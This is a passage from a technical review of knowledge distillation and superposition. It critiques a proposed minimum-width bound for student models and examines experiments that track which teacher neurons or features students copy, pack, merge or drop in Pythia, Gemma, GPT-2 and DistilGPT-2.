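The classical result also allows a decoder that searches for a sparse list of features consistent with the activation. A transformer layer can't do that in one step, because it reads the residual stream through a linear map. Garg and colleagues prove that if a linear read-out has to recover every feature to within a fixed error on every input, the required width grows roughly with the square of the number of active features. Adding a bias and a non-linear function to each read-out barely reduces this width. Their lower limit holds only when few features are active at once (about 11, for 28,700 features and an allowed error of one half), so it can't give a corrected width for a real language model. But a student's layers may need more width than $g$ allows for, unless they can tolerate some wrong readings.

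The sum is a lower bound on the loss whichever features the student keeps, because keeping the most important ones gives the lowest loss possible for that number of features. The assumption that a student does keep the most important features matters when the formula is used to predict the loss that students actually reach, or which features they lose. These predictions require training to find the best set of features, which the proposal assumes without a derivation. In the toy models, a feature's survival also depended on its frequency, its correlations with other features and sometimes the random starting weights. The surviving features still had errors because they interfered with each other.

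The formula fails for dense features, so at best it applies to sparse ones. When every feature is always active ($\alpha = 0$), the logarithm is zero and $g$ is infinite, although the proposal gives its value there as 1. The function has its minimum, 2.7 features per dimension, at 63% sparsity and rises again as features become denser. For features active on 90% of inputs it gives 10.5 per dimension, more than twice as many as for features active on 10%. Yet networks in the toy model kept only one feature per dimension when every feature was always active.

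### The test on toy networks

The bound's proponents first tested it on toy networks with 10, 20 or 40 features and importances proportional to $1/i$. They also varied the sparsity and the teacher's width, for 48 configurations in all, and compared the predicted loss floors with those the students reached. A simpler rule of one feature per dimension predicted the floors less accurately, especially for very sparse features, which supports the general idea that students use superposition.

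The support for the exact formula is weaker. Predicted and observed floors had a correlation of 0.93, but correlation only measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If the true floors were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the predictions were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the correlation would be perfect even though every prediction was 0.4 too high. The proponents note that $R^2$, which also penalises predictions that are too high or too low overall, was negative. This means that predicting the average observed floor every time would have given smaller squared errors than the formula did.

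They also report an accuracy of 93.9% but label it MAPE (mean absolute percentage error). A MAPE of 93.9% would mean that the predictions were off by nearly the full size of the true values on average. They may have reported 100% minus the error instead.

Some of the predictions barely test the formula. At a sparsity of 0.99, it allows 21.7 features per dimension, so a student with two dimensions has room for 43, more than any of these networks had. The only case with a predicted loss above zero is a one-dimensional student with 40 features. The reported accuracy at this sparsity is 100%, but because almost every predicted loss is zero, this result can't show where the limit lies.

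Bal's toy network with 32 features in eight dimensions is more informative. The formula gives it room for up to 53 features and a critical width of five dimensions, but the network still dropped ten features. This is consistent with the bound, which is only a maximum, but it shows that a network can be well above its critical width and still lose features.

The proponents argue that the floors were set by lack of capacity rather than lack of training, because the students' losses levelled off within about 200 steps. But 200 steps is a short time for learning rare features. Other toy networks that Bal trained were still separating their rare features after 1,500 steps.

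### The test on Pythia-410M

The proponents used a real language model, Pythia-410M, as the teacher. It has 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions. They trained SAEs with 32,768 entries on activations from three of its layers and counted about 28,700 features with a sparsity of about 0.992. From these numbers they calculated a critical width of 1,065.

They then distilled the teacher into five students with 24 layers each. The last two columns of the table follow from the formula.

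| Residual-stream width | MLP hidden layer | Parameters | Features the bound allows | Share of 28,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 512 | 18 million | 3,450 | 12% |
| 256 | 1,024 | 45 million | 6,900 | 24% |
| 512 | 2,048 | 127 million | 13,800 | 48% |
| 768 | 3,072 | 247 million | 20,700 | 72% |
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 405 million | 27,600 | 96% |

Wider students had lower final loss, which fell from 1.320 nats per token at width 128 to 0.586 at width 1,024. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.) A second run at width 128 with a different random seed had a final loss within 0.24% of the first run's.

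The losses did not match the formula directly, so the proponents multiplied its predictions by one fitted number and added another. This affine fit had an $R^2$ of 0.993. They interpret the multiplied part as the loss caused by missing features and the added part as a baseline independent of width. Their linear probes could still decode all six coarse concepts tested at width 128, where the bound implies that 88% of the features are gone. They attribute the loss to a long tail of fine-grained features that each matter little.

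If the bound is taken literally, the teacher violates it too. At 27 features per dimension, its 1,024 dimensions have room for about 27,600 features, about 1,100 fewer than the SAEs found in it. This 4% discrepancy could easily be measurement error, but the measurements have larger problems.

### How the sparse autoencoder sets the answer

The average number of dictionary entries active on a token is called L0. It equals $(1-\alpha)F$, so the critical width can also be written as

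$$d^* = L_0 \,\ln\frac{F}{L_0}.$$

For Pythia-410M, the reported values imply an L0 of about 218. The critical width is nearly proportional to L0. For the same 28,700 features, the critical width would be 566 at an L0 of 100 and 1,709 at an L0 of 400. But L0 is largely the researcher's choice, so a stricter sparsity setting could halve the width a student supposedly needs without any change to the teacher. L0 was also higher in layer 8 than in the later layers, so the critical width would differ between layers.

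There may be a correct value of L0, but reconstruction error, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, doesn't identify it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on artificial activations with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the true directions. At an L0 of 5, every entry mixed several correlated features, yet the SAE's reconstruction error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 that the true directions gave under the same limit. At an L0 of 18, the SAE mixed some features but got many right. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend looking for the L0 at which the dictionary's directions overlap least. This worked on the artificial data, and in the language model Gemma-2-2b the L0 it selected agreed with the one at which probes of the SAE's entries performed best. A critical width calculated at an L0 chosen this way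 would be easier to defend.

The feature count has a similar problem, since the 28,700 features fill 88% of a dictionary whose size the researchers chose. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on two text-embedding models. Their theory predicts that larger dictionaries recover more features, starting with the most common. About 70% of the features in their 4,096-entry SAEs had a match in every larger one. The features in a modest dictionary can therefore be quite stable, even though their number mostly reflects the dictionary's size.

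An error in $F$ affects the critical width much less than an error in L0 does, because $F$ appears only inside the logarithm. If Pythia-410M had four times as many features and the same L0, the critical width would rise from 1,065 to about 1,370. The share of features that each student loses would change more, rising from 4% to about 25% at width 1,024.

### What the students' losses measure

The student of width 1,024 has the same architecture as the teacher, so it could in principle hold an exact copy of the teacher's weights, which would bring its loss to zero. Therefore neither a lack of capacity nor a difference in architecture can explain any of its loss of 0.586 nats, though the proponents call the baseline architectural.

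Short training is the more likely cause. Each student trained for 30,000 steps on batches of 32 passages of 512 tokens, or about 0.49 billion tokens in total. The Pythia models trained on 300 billion, about 600 times as many. The proponents took the average loss over the last tenth of the run as the floor. But the learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which shrinks the updates towards the end of a run, so the loss would tend to flatten there whether or not the student had reached its limit. The close agreement between the two seeds doesn't show that the students had reached their limit either, since two equally short runs can stop at the same loss.

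Short training also affected the students unequally. The narrowest was trained on about 27 tokens per parameter and the widest on about 1.2, while a common rule of thumb for training from scratch is 20. If further training would have improved the wider students more, then the part of the loss due to short training varies with width, whereas the affine fit assumes it is constant. Longer training might then increase the differences between the students and make width look more important than it did in this experiment.

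The proponents also fitted a power law in width to the losses, and it supports the same conclusion. The curve levels off at 0.13 nats, so most of the remaining 0.586 nats would still disappear as the student got wider, whereas the bound implies no gain beyond 1,065 dimensions. With only five data points, neither extrapolation is reliable.

The high $R^2$ of the affine fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The proponents report that the importances of the SAE features fall roughly as $1/i$. For such importances, the sum over the missing features is approximately

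$$\sum_{i=d\,g(\alpha)+1}^{F} \frac{1}{i} \;\approx\; \ln\frac{F}{d\,g(\alpha)} \;=\; \ln\frac{d^*}{d} \;=\; \ln d^* - \ln d.$$

The fit multiplies this by one free parameter and adds another, which absorbs $\ln d^*$ and leaves a straight line in the logarithm of the width. Any critical width above 1,024 would therefore have fitted the five losses equally well, as would any form of $g$ that gives such a width. The fit shows that the loss falls by about the same amount each time the width doubles, which many explanations would predict.

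One such explanation is the output layer. It produces about 50,000 logits, but its rank, the number of independent directions in which they can vary, can't exceed the residual stream's width. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) froze several trained language models and trained new output layers of limited rank on their final activations. Predictions became noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. Each model's internal features stayed the same, so only the output layer could have made the predictions worse.

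Four of the five students have a width below 1,000. A student of width 128 generally can't reproduce logits that vary in up to 1,024 directions, even if its earlier layers represent everything the teacher does. This limits the student's output rather than the number of features it can represent, and it doesn't depend on sparsity. A researcher could distinguish this limit from a limit on features by giving a narrow student a more expressive output layer. If the student's loss then fell sharply, much of the loss that seemed to come from missing features would have come from the original output layer.

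### Distillation scaling laws

Busbridge and colleagues predict a student's loss without counting features at all. They fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs, with the student's number of parameters $N_S$, its number of training tokens $D_S$ and the teacher's loss $L_T$ as inputs:

$$L_S = L_T + G\left(\frac{2243}{N_S^{0.321}}+\frac{24181}{D_S^{0.637}}\right)^{0.764}, \qquad G \approx L_T^{-2.55}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{1.315\,\tilde{L}_S}\right)^{11.1}\right)^{-47}$$

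These losses are cross-entropies, which measure how well a model predicts real text, not how closely it imitates the teacher. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the student would have reached without a teacher, and the numbers come from the fit. The bracket after $G$ shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, while $G$ grows as the teacher improves relative to the student. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term but raises the second, and at some point the student gets worse, which is the capacity gap. The teacher's size doesn't appear because in these experiments it mattered only through the teacher's loss. Predictions were typically within about 1% of the observed losses.

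Under this law, the term in $N_S$ keeps a fixed-size student's loss above the teacher's, even with unlimited tokens. This minimum gap shrinks smoothly as the student grows and doesn't reach zero at any critical size. The law also can't show whether width is the limit, because the models kept roughly the same proportions, so the wider ones were also deeper.

Busbridge and colleagues fitted a simpler law to models trained without a teacher, and it gives a rough idea of what short training might have cost the Pythia students:

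$$L(N,D) = 1.220 + \left(\frac{3355}{N^{0.408}} + \frac{18186}{D^{0.431}}\right)^{0.452}$$

Here $N$ excludes embedding parameters, so it is about 302 million for Pythia-410M. The law gives this model a loss of 2.37 after training on 300 billion tokens and 3.18 after 0.49 billion. The difference of 0.81 nats is larger than the 0.586 that the proponents measured at the same width, so short training alone could account for the whole baseline.

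For the narrowest student, which has about 4.7 million parameters outside its vocabulary, the law predicts a loss of 4.00 after 0.49 billion tokens. The predicted gap between this student and the widest one is 0.82 nats, while the measured gap was 0.73. An affine fit like the proponents' would give an $R^2$ of about 0.97 on the law's five predicted losses, even though the law has no terms for features or superposition.

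These comparisons are loose. The law describes ordinary training on different text, while the Pythia students imitated a teacher at a temperature of 2. The smallest model in Busbridge and colleagues' study had 143 million parameters, so applying the law to a model with 4.7 million means extrapolating far below that size. Still, one would expect small models trained on little data to have losses of roughly the observed size and order, whatever happens to their features.

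Busbridge and colleagues also compared the confidence of 198-million-parameter students with that of their teachers. When a student was confident, the teacher was about equally confident, but when it was unsure, it tended to be less confident than the teacher. This mismatch grew with the teacher's size. They suggest that small students have difficulty learning unlikely outcomes. This may reflect a loss of rare features, but part of the mismatch was due to training and not to the students' size, since more tokens reduced it for every teacher size when students were trained on the teacher's full probabilities.

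### Missing features or noisy ones

The claim that the narrowest student lost 88% of the Pythia teacher's features comes from the formula. Nobody tracked individual features from the teacher to its students. If the teacher is in strong superposition, a narrow student might keep every feature, but with more interference between them. The students' losses would also rise as width fell in that case.

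The six probes can't distinguish between these possibilities. Coarse concepts are common and useful, so they would be among the 3,450 features that the bound lets the narrowest student keep. They would also survive if the student used strong superposition, or if it had merged each fine-grained feature into its family. A more useful test would use features across the full range of frequency and importance, including many that the formula places just above and just below the cut-off for each width. If the formula is right, probes should succeed on most features above the cut-off and fail on most of those below it. If the features are only noisier, accuracy should decline gradually, with no break at the cut-off.

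The general idea behind the bound still holds despite these objections. A layer of limited width can hold only a limited number of features at a given accuracy, though it can hold more when they are sparser. With depth and training tokens fixed, narrower Pythia students also imitate the teacher less well, while coarse concepts remain readable in a student an eighth as wide as the teacher. The figure of 1,065 dimensions isn't justified, because it depends on the SAE's settings, and neither is the division of the loss into missing features and a fixed baseline. A researcher could use the formula to compare teachers whose SAEs have identical settings, but shouldn't use it to choose a student's width.

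### A student as a projection of its teacher

Another analysis from 2026 describes limited capacity without superposition. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, model the teacher as a linear classifier with a list of weights $w_*$, one for each input feature. The student starts from weights $w_0$ and learns from the teacher's soft labels. If it has enough capacity, it ends at

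$$\hat{w} = w_0 + P_X(w_* - w_0),$$

where $P_X$ projects onto the directions in which the transfer data vary. The student learns the part of the teacher's knowledge that the data expose and keeps its starting weights everywhere else. For a student with too little capacity, Dang and colleagues restrict the weights to a smaller subspace. The student then learns only along the directions that remain when the data are projected onto that subspace.

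Suppose the teacher gives "French" a weight of 3, "legal" 2 and "medical" 1, and each input activates just one of these features. The student starts with weights of zero and has no way to represent "medical". The transfer data contain French and medical inputs but no legal ones, so the student ends up with weights of 3, 0 and 0. It could learn "legal" if the transfer data included legal inputs, but it lacks the capacity to learn "medical" from any data. The final loss on a mixture of all three kinds of input would not distinguish these two causes.

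The low-capacity formula fails when a feature the student can't represent is correlated with one it can. Suppose "French" and "medical" are always active together in the transfer data, with equal strength. The teacher's labels then reflect their combined weight of 4. The formula still gives the student a weight of 3 for "French", but training would push it to 4, because a weight of 4 reproduces the labels exactly. The student would then respond too strongly to French text that isn't medical, which is close to merging the two features.

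The projection model also leaves out packing, in which a student represents more features than it has dimensions. A linear student keeps at most one independent direction per dimension, so a student with 128 dimensions would keep at most 128, while the minimum-width formula allows 3,450 features. The projection model almost certainly underestimates how many sparse features a non-linear student can keep.

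Dang and colleagues use it to explain an experiment on language models. They fine-tuned students of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on maths solutions written by larger models. For each problem, they chose either the most or the least likely solution, according to the student's probabilities before fine-tuning. After five passes through the data, the 1.5-billion-parameter student did better with the likely solutions on nine of ten tests and tied on the other, while the 8-billion-parameter student did better with the unlikely ones on nine of ten. They argue that unlikely solutions contain knowledge outside the smaller student's subspace. The two students come from different generations of the Qwen family, so size was not the only difference. The larger student's result also depended on training time. After one pass, it too did better with the likely solutions on nine of ten tests, and a researcher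 who stopped there might have concluded that it lacked the capacity to learn from the unlikely ones.

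## Experiments that compress a single layer

Unlike the Pythia experiment, two experiments from 2026 followed individual features from teacher to student. In both, the teacher is one MLP layer of a language model, and the student is another MLP layer trained to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The researchers treat the teacher's neurons as its features, so they don't need a dictionary and can compare the two layers' weights directly.

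### The two layers and their students

Korznikov and colleagues compressed the middle layer of the small sparse model they had used to test SAEs and transcoders. The student has 1,024 neurons. The teacher can have at most eight active neurons per token, but the student has no such limit.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compressed layer 17 of the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. Their students have the same gated design as the teacher, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two linear projections of the input, one passed through a non-linear function. They trained the students on about 330 million tokens of educational web text.

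| | Sparse model | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 256 dimensions | 2,560 dimensions |
| Teacher's neurons | 8,192 | 10,240 |
| Student's neurons | 1,024 | 1,280, 2,560, 5,120 or 10,240 |
| Training steps | 50,000 | 80,000 |
| Output variance left unexplained | 7.8% | 15.2% (narrowest) to 2.3% (widest) |

Counting each neuron as one feature is safer in the sparse model, whose neurons are easier to describe. It is an approximation in Gemma because a neuron can have different functions in different texts, as Shone and Dunlap found. A student might keep only one of those functions.

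Both experiments narrow the MLP's hidden layer and leave the residual stream at its full width. The student receives the teacher's exact inputs, and those inputs continue along the stream whatever the student does. The student can therefore lose something the layer computes, but not information that was already in the stream. The results are weak evidence about students with a narrower residual stream, which is the case the toy models describe best.

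The students were also trained only to reduce the squared error in one layer's output, and a smaller error doesn't necessarily mean the model's predictions change less. When Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced MLP layers with their most active neurons and a linear correction, the predictions changed less than with transcoders, even though the transcoders reproduced the layers' outputs more accurately. Leaving 15% of the variance unexplained might therefore damage the predictions a lot or very little.

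### How many neurons the students copied

Shabalin and Piotrowski count a teacher neuron as matched if its input and output directions each have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single student neuron. The third column below assumes that each student neuron matches at most one teacher neuron.

| Student's neurons | Teacher neurons matched | Share of student neurons that are copies | Most that could be matched |
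|---|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% | 73% | 100% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% | 56% | 50% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | 25% | 25% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 7% | 12.5% |

Narrower students used a smaller share of their neurons to copy the teacher's. If every student had copied as many neurons as it had room for, the second column would equal the last. The narrowest student had only about 92 copies among its 1,280 neurons, yet it explained 85% of the variance in the teacher's output.

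This differs from what theory predicts for a simpler case. In *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) studied a teacher network with one hidden layer, whose $k$ neurons are equally important and read perpendicular directions of a normally distributed input, and a student with $n < k$ neurons. They considered arrangements in which each student neuron either copies one teacher neuron or averages a group of them. For a smooth, S-shaped activation function, they proved that in the best such arrangement, $n-1$ student neurons are exact copies and the last one averages the remaining teacher neurons. With 10 teacher neurons and 4 student neurons, the student would copy three teacher neurons and average the other seven.

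In the simulations, training always reached this arrangement when the student had less than about 46% as many neurons as the teacher. Above about 60%, each student neuron became an approximate copy of a different teacher neuron. Between these limits, training could reach either arrangement. Results with ReLU were similar. In all these cases, nearly every student neuron was a copy of a teacher neuron or close to one.

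The Gemma students may have copied less because their teacher's neurons are sparse. In the theoretical network, every neuron responds to almost every input, and toy models also avoid superposition when features are this dense. Each of Gemma's neurons is strongly active on only a few tokens, so a student can use one neuron to represent several of them with little added error. The input directions of Gemma's 10,240 neurons also can't all be perpendicular in a stream of 2,560 dimensions, and the neurons differ greatly in importance.

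The high explained variance does not prove sharing, though. A few very strong neurons may account for much of the layer's output, in which case the student could reproduce much of it by copying only those neurons. Part of the output may also be close to a linear function of the input, which a narrow student could learn without representing any particular neuron.

### Which neurons they copied

The best predictor Shabalin and Piotrowski found of whether a teacher neuron was matched was its activation energy, the average square of its activation over many tokens. This energy varies by four orders of magnitude across the layer. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen matched neuron has more energy than a randomly chosen unmatched one, was 0.73 for the student with 10,240 neurons and rose to 0.83, 0.90 and 0.94 for successively narrower students.

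Some of this rise is a statistical effect. The narrowest student's few matches come from the extreme end of the range, which makes them easier to distinguish from the rest. If matching depended on the logarithm of a neuron's energy plus random variation, both normally distributed, and this link were equally strong at every width, the AUC would still rise from 0.73 to about 0.84. The observed AUC is 0.94, so energy probably matters more when the student has fewer neurons.

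Energy combines how often a neuron is active with how strongly. For a neuron that is either on or off,

$$\text{energy} = \text{frequency} \times (\text{strength when active})^2.$$

A neuron active on 1% of tokens at strength 1 has an energy of 0.01, and so does one active on 0.01% of tokens at strength 10. The result therefore doesn't show that students lose neurons because they are rare. Showing this would require comparing neurons of equal strength and different frequency.

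It does fit the toy model's rule that a network should drop the features with the smallest product of frequency and importance. If a student drops a neuron and nothing else compensates, the squared error rises by the neuron's energy times the squared length of its output vector, and this increase depends mostly on the energy. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), which proposed the minimum width, likewise defined a feature's importance as its average squared activation.

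### Neurons that a full-width student missed

A lack of capacity can't explain the errors of the student with 10,240 neurons, because it had exactly the teacher's architecture and could have copied every neuron and reached zero error. It failed to match 27% of the teacher's neurons, or 48% with a stricter threshold of 0.9. It often copied the output directions perfectly, but the input directions were less accurate.

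Slow learning is one likely reason. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) analyses a student with one hidden layer learning from a teacher whose neurons have output weights proportional to $1/p^{\beta}$, where $p$ is the neuron's rank. The student's width and the number of training steps limit its error separately. The weakest of the teacher's $P$ neurons takes about $P^{\beta}$ times as long to learn as the strongest, which is the ratio of their weights. A range of four orders of magnitude in energy corresponds to a hundredfold range in strength, so if the same rule held in Gemma, the weakest neurons would take about 100 times as long to learn as the strongest.

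Too little data can also make extra neurons useless or harmful. In the theoretical setting of *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026), a student's test error fell with its width up to a critical point and then rose, so a narrower student could do better than one as wide as its teacher. Among the Gemma students, the full-width one had the lowest error, so there was no sign of this effect.

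An experiment on a mixture-of-experts model shows that a transcoder can miss neurons even when it has room for all of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on one layer of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The layer's experts have 131,584 neurons in total, so a typical transcoder with 262,144 entries has room for about two per neuron, one for positive activations and one for negative. When trained from random weights, the transcoder matched only 25.6% of the neurons. It tended to match those that were active more often, and activation frequency predicted whether a neuron was matched with an AUC of 0.79.

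They then trained another transcoder whose entries started with the input directions of randomly chosen teacher neurons, plus a little noise. The output directions started at zero, so training still had to learn that half of each match. This transcoder matched 44.0% of the neurons, and the AUC for frequency fell to 0.63. A rare neuron was more likely to be matched when an entry started near its input direction, so frequency had apparently predicted which neurons training would find as well as which ones were worth keeping.

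The transcoders can use only 32 entries per token, whereas the Qwen layer runs several thousand neurons on each token, so the transcoders were constrained despite their large dictionaries. Some matches may also have survived only because changing the initial input directions would not have reduced the loss. In a Gemma layer, transcoders that started from the teacher's neurons reached the same loss as ordinary ones, only sooner. Two students can therefore reproduce a layer equally well while copying different numbers of its neurons, and an unmatched neuron may not mean the student has lost anything.

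The full-width student, with an unmatched share of 27%, is the baseline for the narrower ones. Halving the hidden layer raised that share to 72%, and only the increase can be a result of narrowing. Even the increase may be partly due to training, because a narrower student may also learn its weaker neurons more slowly.

### Evidence for packing

A teacher neuron with no copy can still be packed, if several student neurons represent it together. To look for this in the sparse model, Korznikov and colleagues took all the tokens on which a teacher neuron $t_i$ is active and averaged each student neuron's activation over them. They then divided by the total, so that the shares add up to 1:

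$$a(s_j \mid t_i) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s_j \mid t_i \text{ active}]}{\sum_{k} \mathbb{E}[s_k \mid t_i \text{ active}]}.$$

These shares are the teacher neuron's footprint in the student. About 20 of the 1,024 student neurons account for 80% of a typical footprint. A similar calculation in the other direction gives each teacher neuron's share of a student neuron's activity, and about 150 teacher neurons account for 80% of that activity.

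Korznikov and colleagues describe this asymmetry as the expected signature of superposition, but most of it follows from the layer sizes. If 8,192 teacher neurons each use 20 student neurons, then each of the 1,024 student neurons serves 160 teacher neurons on average. It is more informative that each teacher neuron's footprint covers only about 2% of the student's neurons. A random baseline did not have this structure.

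One student neuron, number 310, shows what such sharing can look like. Its four most influential teacher neurons have unrelated functions:

- One is active on "own" and promotes names of body parts.
- One is active on "they" and promotes verbs.
- One is active on "together" and promotes "again" or "in".
- One is active on "upon" and promotes expressions of time.

A token can't be both "own" and "upon", so these four teacher neurons should almost never be active at the same time. Toy models predict that such features will share space because they rarely interfere. A later layer could use the rest of each footprint to determine which of the four is present. This is a single example, and Korznikov and colleagues did not test how well the student's activations distinguish the four.

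This neuron may have several functions because the student lacks the teacher's limit of eight active neurons per token, rather than because it has fewer neurons. Other models that Korznikov and colleagues trained from scratch suggest that the limit matters more. Removing it while keeping 8,192 neurons per layer lowered the accuracy with which written descriptions predict neurons' activity from 87% to 67%. Also reducing each layer to 1,024 neurons lowered the accuracy only to 61%. A student with 8,192 neurons and no limit would have been a useful control.

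Another reason for caution is Cammarata's conclusion that neurons often appear to have several functions for ordinary reasons other than a shortage of neurons. In the image model InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, which many researchers took as evidence of superposition. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. Neuron 310 does combine unrelated functions, unlike the neurons in his smaller image models, but it comes from a layer that had to imitate an unusually sparse teacher.

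A student neuron's weights are also related to those of the teacher neurons it represents. For each student neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the teacher's weight vectors in proportion to each teacher neuron's share. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the student neuron's own weights, compared with 0.15 after shuffling, and the result held for both input and output weights. The squared cosine is 0.36, so the average accounts for only roughly a third of a typical student weight vector's squared length.

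For Gemma, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether the student's output still carries a neuron's signal. For each teacher neuron, they took the tokens on which it is among the layer's 32 most active neurons. They measured the layer's output along the neuron's output direction on those tokens and on all others, and calculated the *separation*:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean on its top-32 tokens} - \text{mean on other tokens}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

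A neuron counts as represented if the student's output keeps at least 70% of the teacher's separation $d$. In the student with 2,560 neurons, about 7% of teacher neurons met this threshold without a match in the weights, while 9% had a match under a looser definition. Comparing weights alone would therefore have missed almost half of the represented neurons.

They also used regression to predict each teacher neuron's activation from the activations of all the student's neurons. The median share of variance explained was 86% for matched neurons and 62% for those that passed the separation test without a match. The second group fits the definition of packing, since its neurons can be recovered but with more error. However, its median was only modestly higher than the 53% for neurons of similar energy in neither group.

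The student has no copy of teacher neuron 4300, which responds to the opening bracket of an aside and makes further brackets more likely. The student neuron with the closest weights has a similarity of only 0.256. Student neuron 1224 responds to opening brackets before citations, but it writes in a different direction and has the wrong sign along neuron 4300's output direction. It contributes −6.2 to the separation, while the student as a whole reaches +1.8.

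Other punctuation neurons more than offset it. The largest contributions come from neurons for dashes, for commas and line breaks, and for digits. The dash neuron alone adds 3.1, although it is only weakly aligned with neuron 4300 and also helps separate several other teacher neurons. Someone who searched the student for a bracket neuron would have found neuron 1224 and misunderstood how the student reproduces this part of the layer's output.

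### Evidence for merging

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether related teacher neurons end up in the same student neurons by comparing their footprints. They measured the difference between footprints with total variation distance, which is 0 for identical footprints and 1 for footprints with nothing in common. The average distance was about 0.29 for pairs of teacher neurons that are often active together and 0.44 for pairs that tend not to be. They conclude that the student absorbs co-occurring features into the same neurons.

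The measure would give some difference of this kind for any student. A footprint is an average over the tokens on which a teacher neuron is active, so two neurons that are always active on the same tokens have identical footprints, even if the student represents them completely separately.

Partial overlap has the same effect. Suppose two teacher neurons share a third of their active tokens, and the student's responses on the remaining tokens differ as much as they do for an anti-correlated pair. If the student's total activity is about the same on every token, the distance is two thirds of 0.44, or 0.29, which is the observed value. This much overlap is plausible for these pairs. Korznikov and colleagues counted two neurons as co-occurring if their pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than by chance, was above 5. Two neurons of average frequency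 that share a third of their tokens have a value of 5.8 with natural logarithms.

A fairer test would use only tokens on which exactly one neuron of the pair is active. If the student's activations were still nearly the same whichever neuron was active, the student would have merged the two. If the activations differed, the student would have kept the two distinct but packed them close together.

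The distance of 0.44 for anti-correlated pairs means that even their footprints have 56% in common. If each footprint were mostly a random set of 20 of the 1,024 student neurons, two footprints would hardly overlap. Some student neurons must therefore be active on a wide range of inputs and appear in many footprints, so not all of the 20 are specific to one teacher neuron.

The Gemma experiment does not directly test merging. The teacher already seems to group brackets and dashes, at least in part. On 87 of the 100 tokens where the dash neuron is most active, neuron 4300 is also among the 32 most active neurons in the teacher. The dash neuron's role in reproducing neuron 4300 therefore does not show that the student combined brackets and dashes into one feature for interruptions.

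### Evidence for dropping

Neither experiment clearly shows that a student dropped a neuron, but the average error can't rule it out. One neuron in the sparse teacher layer responds to the moral at the end of a story, in phrases such as "learned a lesson", and is active on 0.03% of tokens. If it accounts for an eighth of the output's variance when active, losing it entirely would raise the unexplained variance by only about 0.004 percentage points. The student's total unexplained variance of 7.8% could therefore include the loss of about 2,000 such neurons, a quarter of the layer.

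In the Gemma student with 2,560 neurons, more than 80% of teacher neurons failed the separation test. The test is too strict to count these neurons as dropped, because a regression on the student's neurons could still recover 53% of the variance for a typical neuron that failed. But the regression may overstate how much the student learned from the teacher. A teacher neuron's activation is a function of the layer's input, so any large set of neurons that receives the same input will predict it to some extent. Running the same regression on an untrained student would show how much of the 53% comes from imitating the teacher.

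This comparison mostly leaves out the weakest neurons, which are the most likely to be dropped. Shabalin and Piotrowski matched the neurons that failed both tests to the others by energy, which is right for judging the tests but favours strong neurons. The evidence that the narrow student drops neurons would be much stronger if regression failed for weak neurons in that student but succeeded for the same neurons in the full-width student.

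## Comparisons of whole students with their teachers

In the single-layer experiments, the student received the teacher's exact inputs. A complete student computes each layer's inputs itself, so an error in an early layer can spread to all the later ones. Researchers have looked most closely at GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. Their residual streams are equally wide, so comparing them tests the effect of having fewer layers.

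### Number sequences in GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2

Haskins and Adams gave GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 short texts that contain a rising sequence of numbers and stop where the next number should follow. They measured the logit difference, the logit of the correct number minus that of the last number in the text. It averaged 6.11 in GPT-2 and 3.75 in DistilGPT-2. They then ablated each attention head and MLP layer, replacing its output with its average over texts with scrambled numbers. The components whose ablation lowered the logit difference by at least 20% make up the model's circuit for the task. In both models, the circuit on its own kept about 80% of the logit difference, and ablating the whole circuit lowered the difference to slightly below zero.

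The table shows how far the logit difference fell when they ablated the main attention heads.

| Role of the head | GPT-2 | Fall | DistilGPT-2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated items | Layer 1, head 5 | 28% | None found | – |
| Detects numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | 33% | Layer 2, head 4 | 88% |
| Moves numbers to the last token | Layer 7, head 11 | 42% | Layer 3, head 11 | 73% |
| Finds the next number | Layer 9, head 1 | 35% | Layer 4, head 1 | 78% |

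Haskins and Adams conclude that the student relies more heavily on fewer components and lacks the teacher's backups. The percentages somewhat exaggerate the difference between the two models, because the student starts from a smaller logit difference. Ablating each of the three shared heads lowers the logit difference by 2.0, 2.5 and 2.1 logits in GPT-2, and by 3.3, 2.7 and 2.9 in DistilGPT-2. The student's drops are 1.1 to 1.6 times the teacher's when measured in logits, compared with 1.7 to 2.6 times when measured in percentages.

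Haskins and Adams also compared the MLP layers, using the three main directions in which each layer's output varies. The student's MLP 4 resembled both MLP 9 and MLP 10 of the teacher, with cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69. All three layers help compute the next number, so Haskins and Adams conclude that the student merged two layers into one. Merging layers is different from merging features, because if two layers do much the same job, one can replace both without losing any distinction between inputs. The student also has no clear counterpart to the teacher's MLP 8. Its absence is an improvement, since MLP 8 nudges the output towards repeating the last number.

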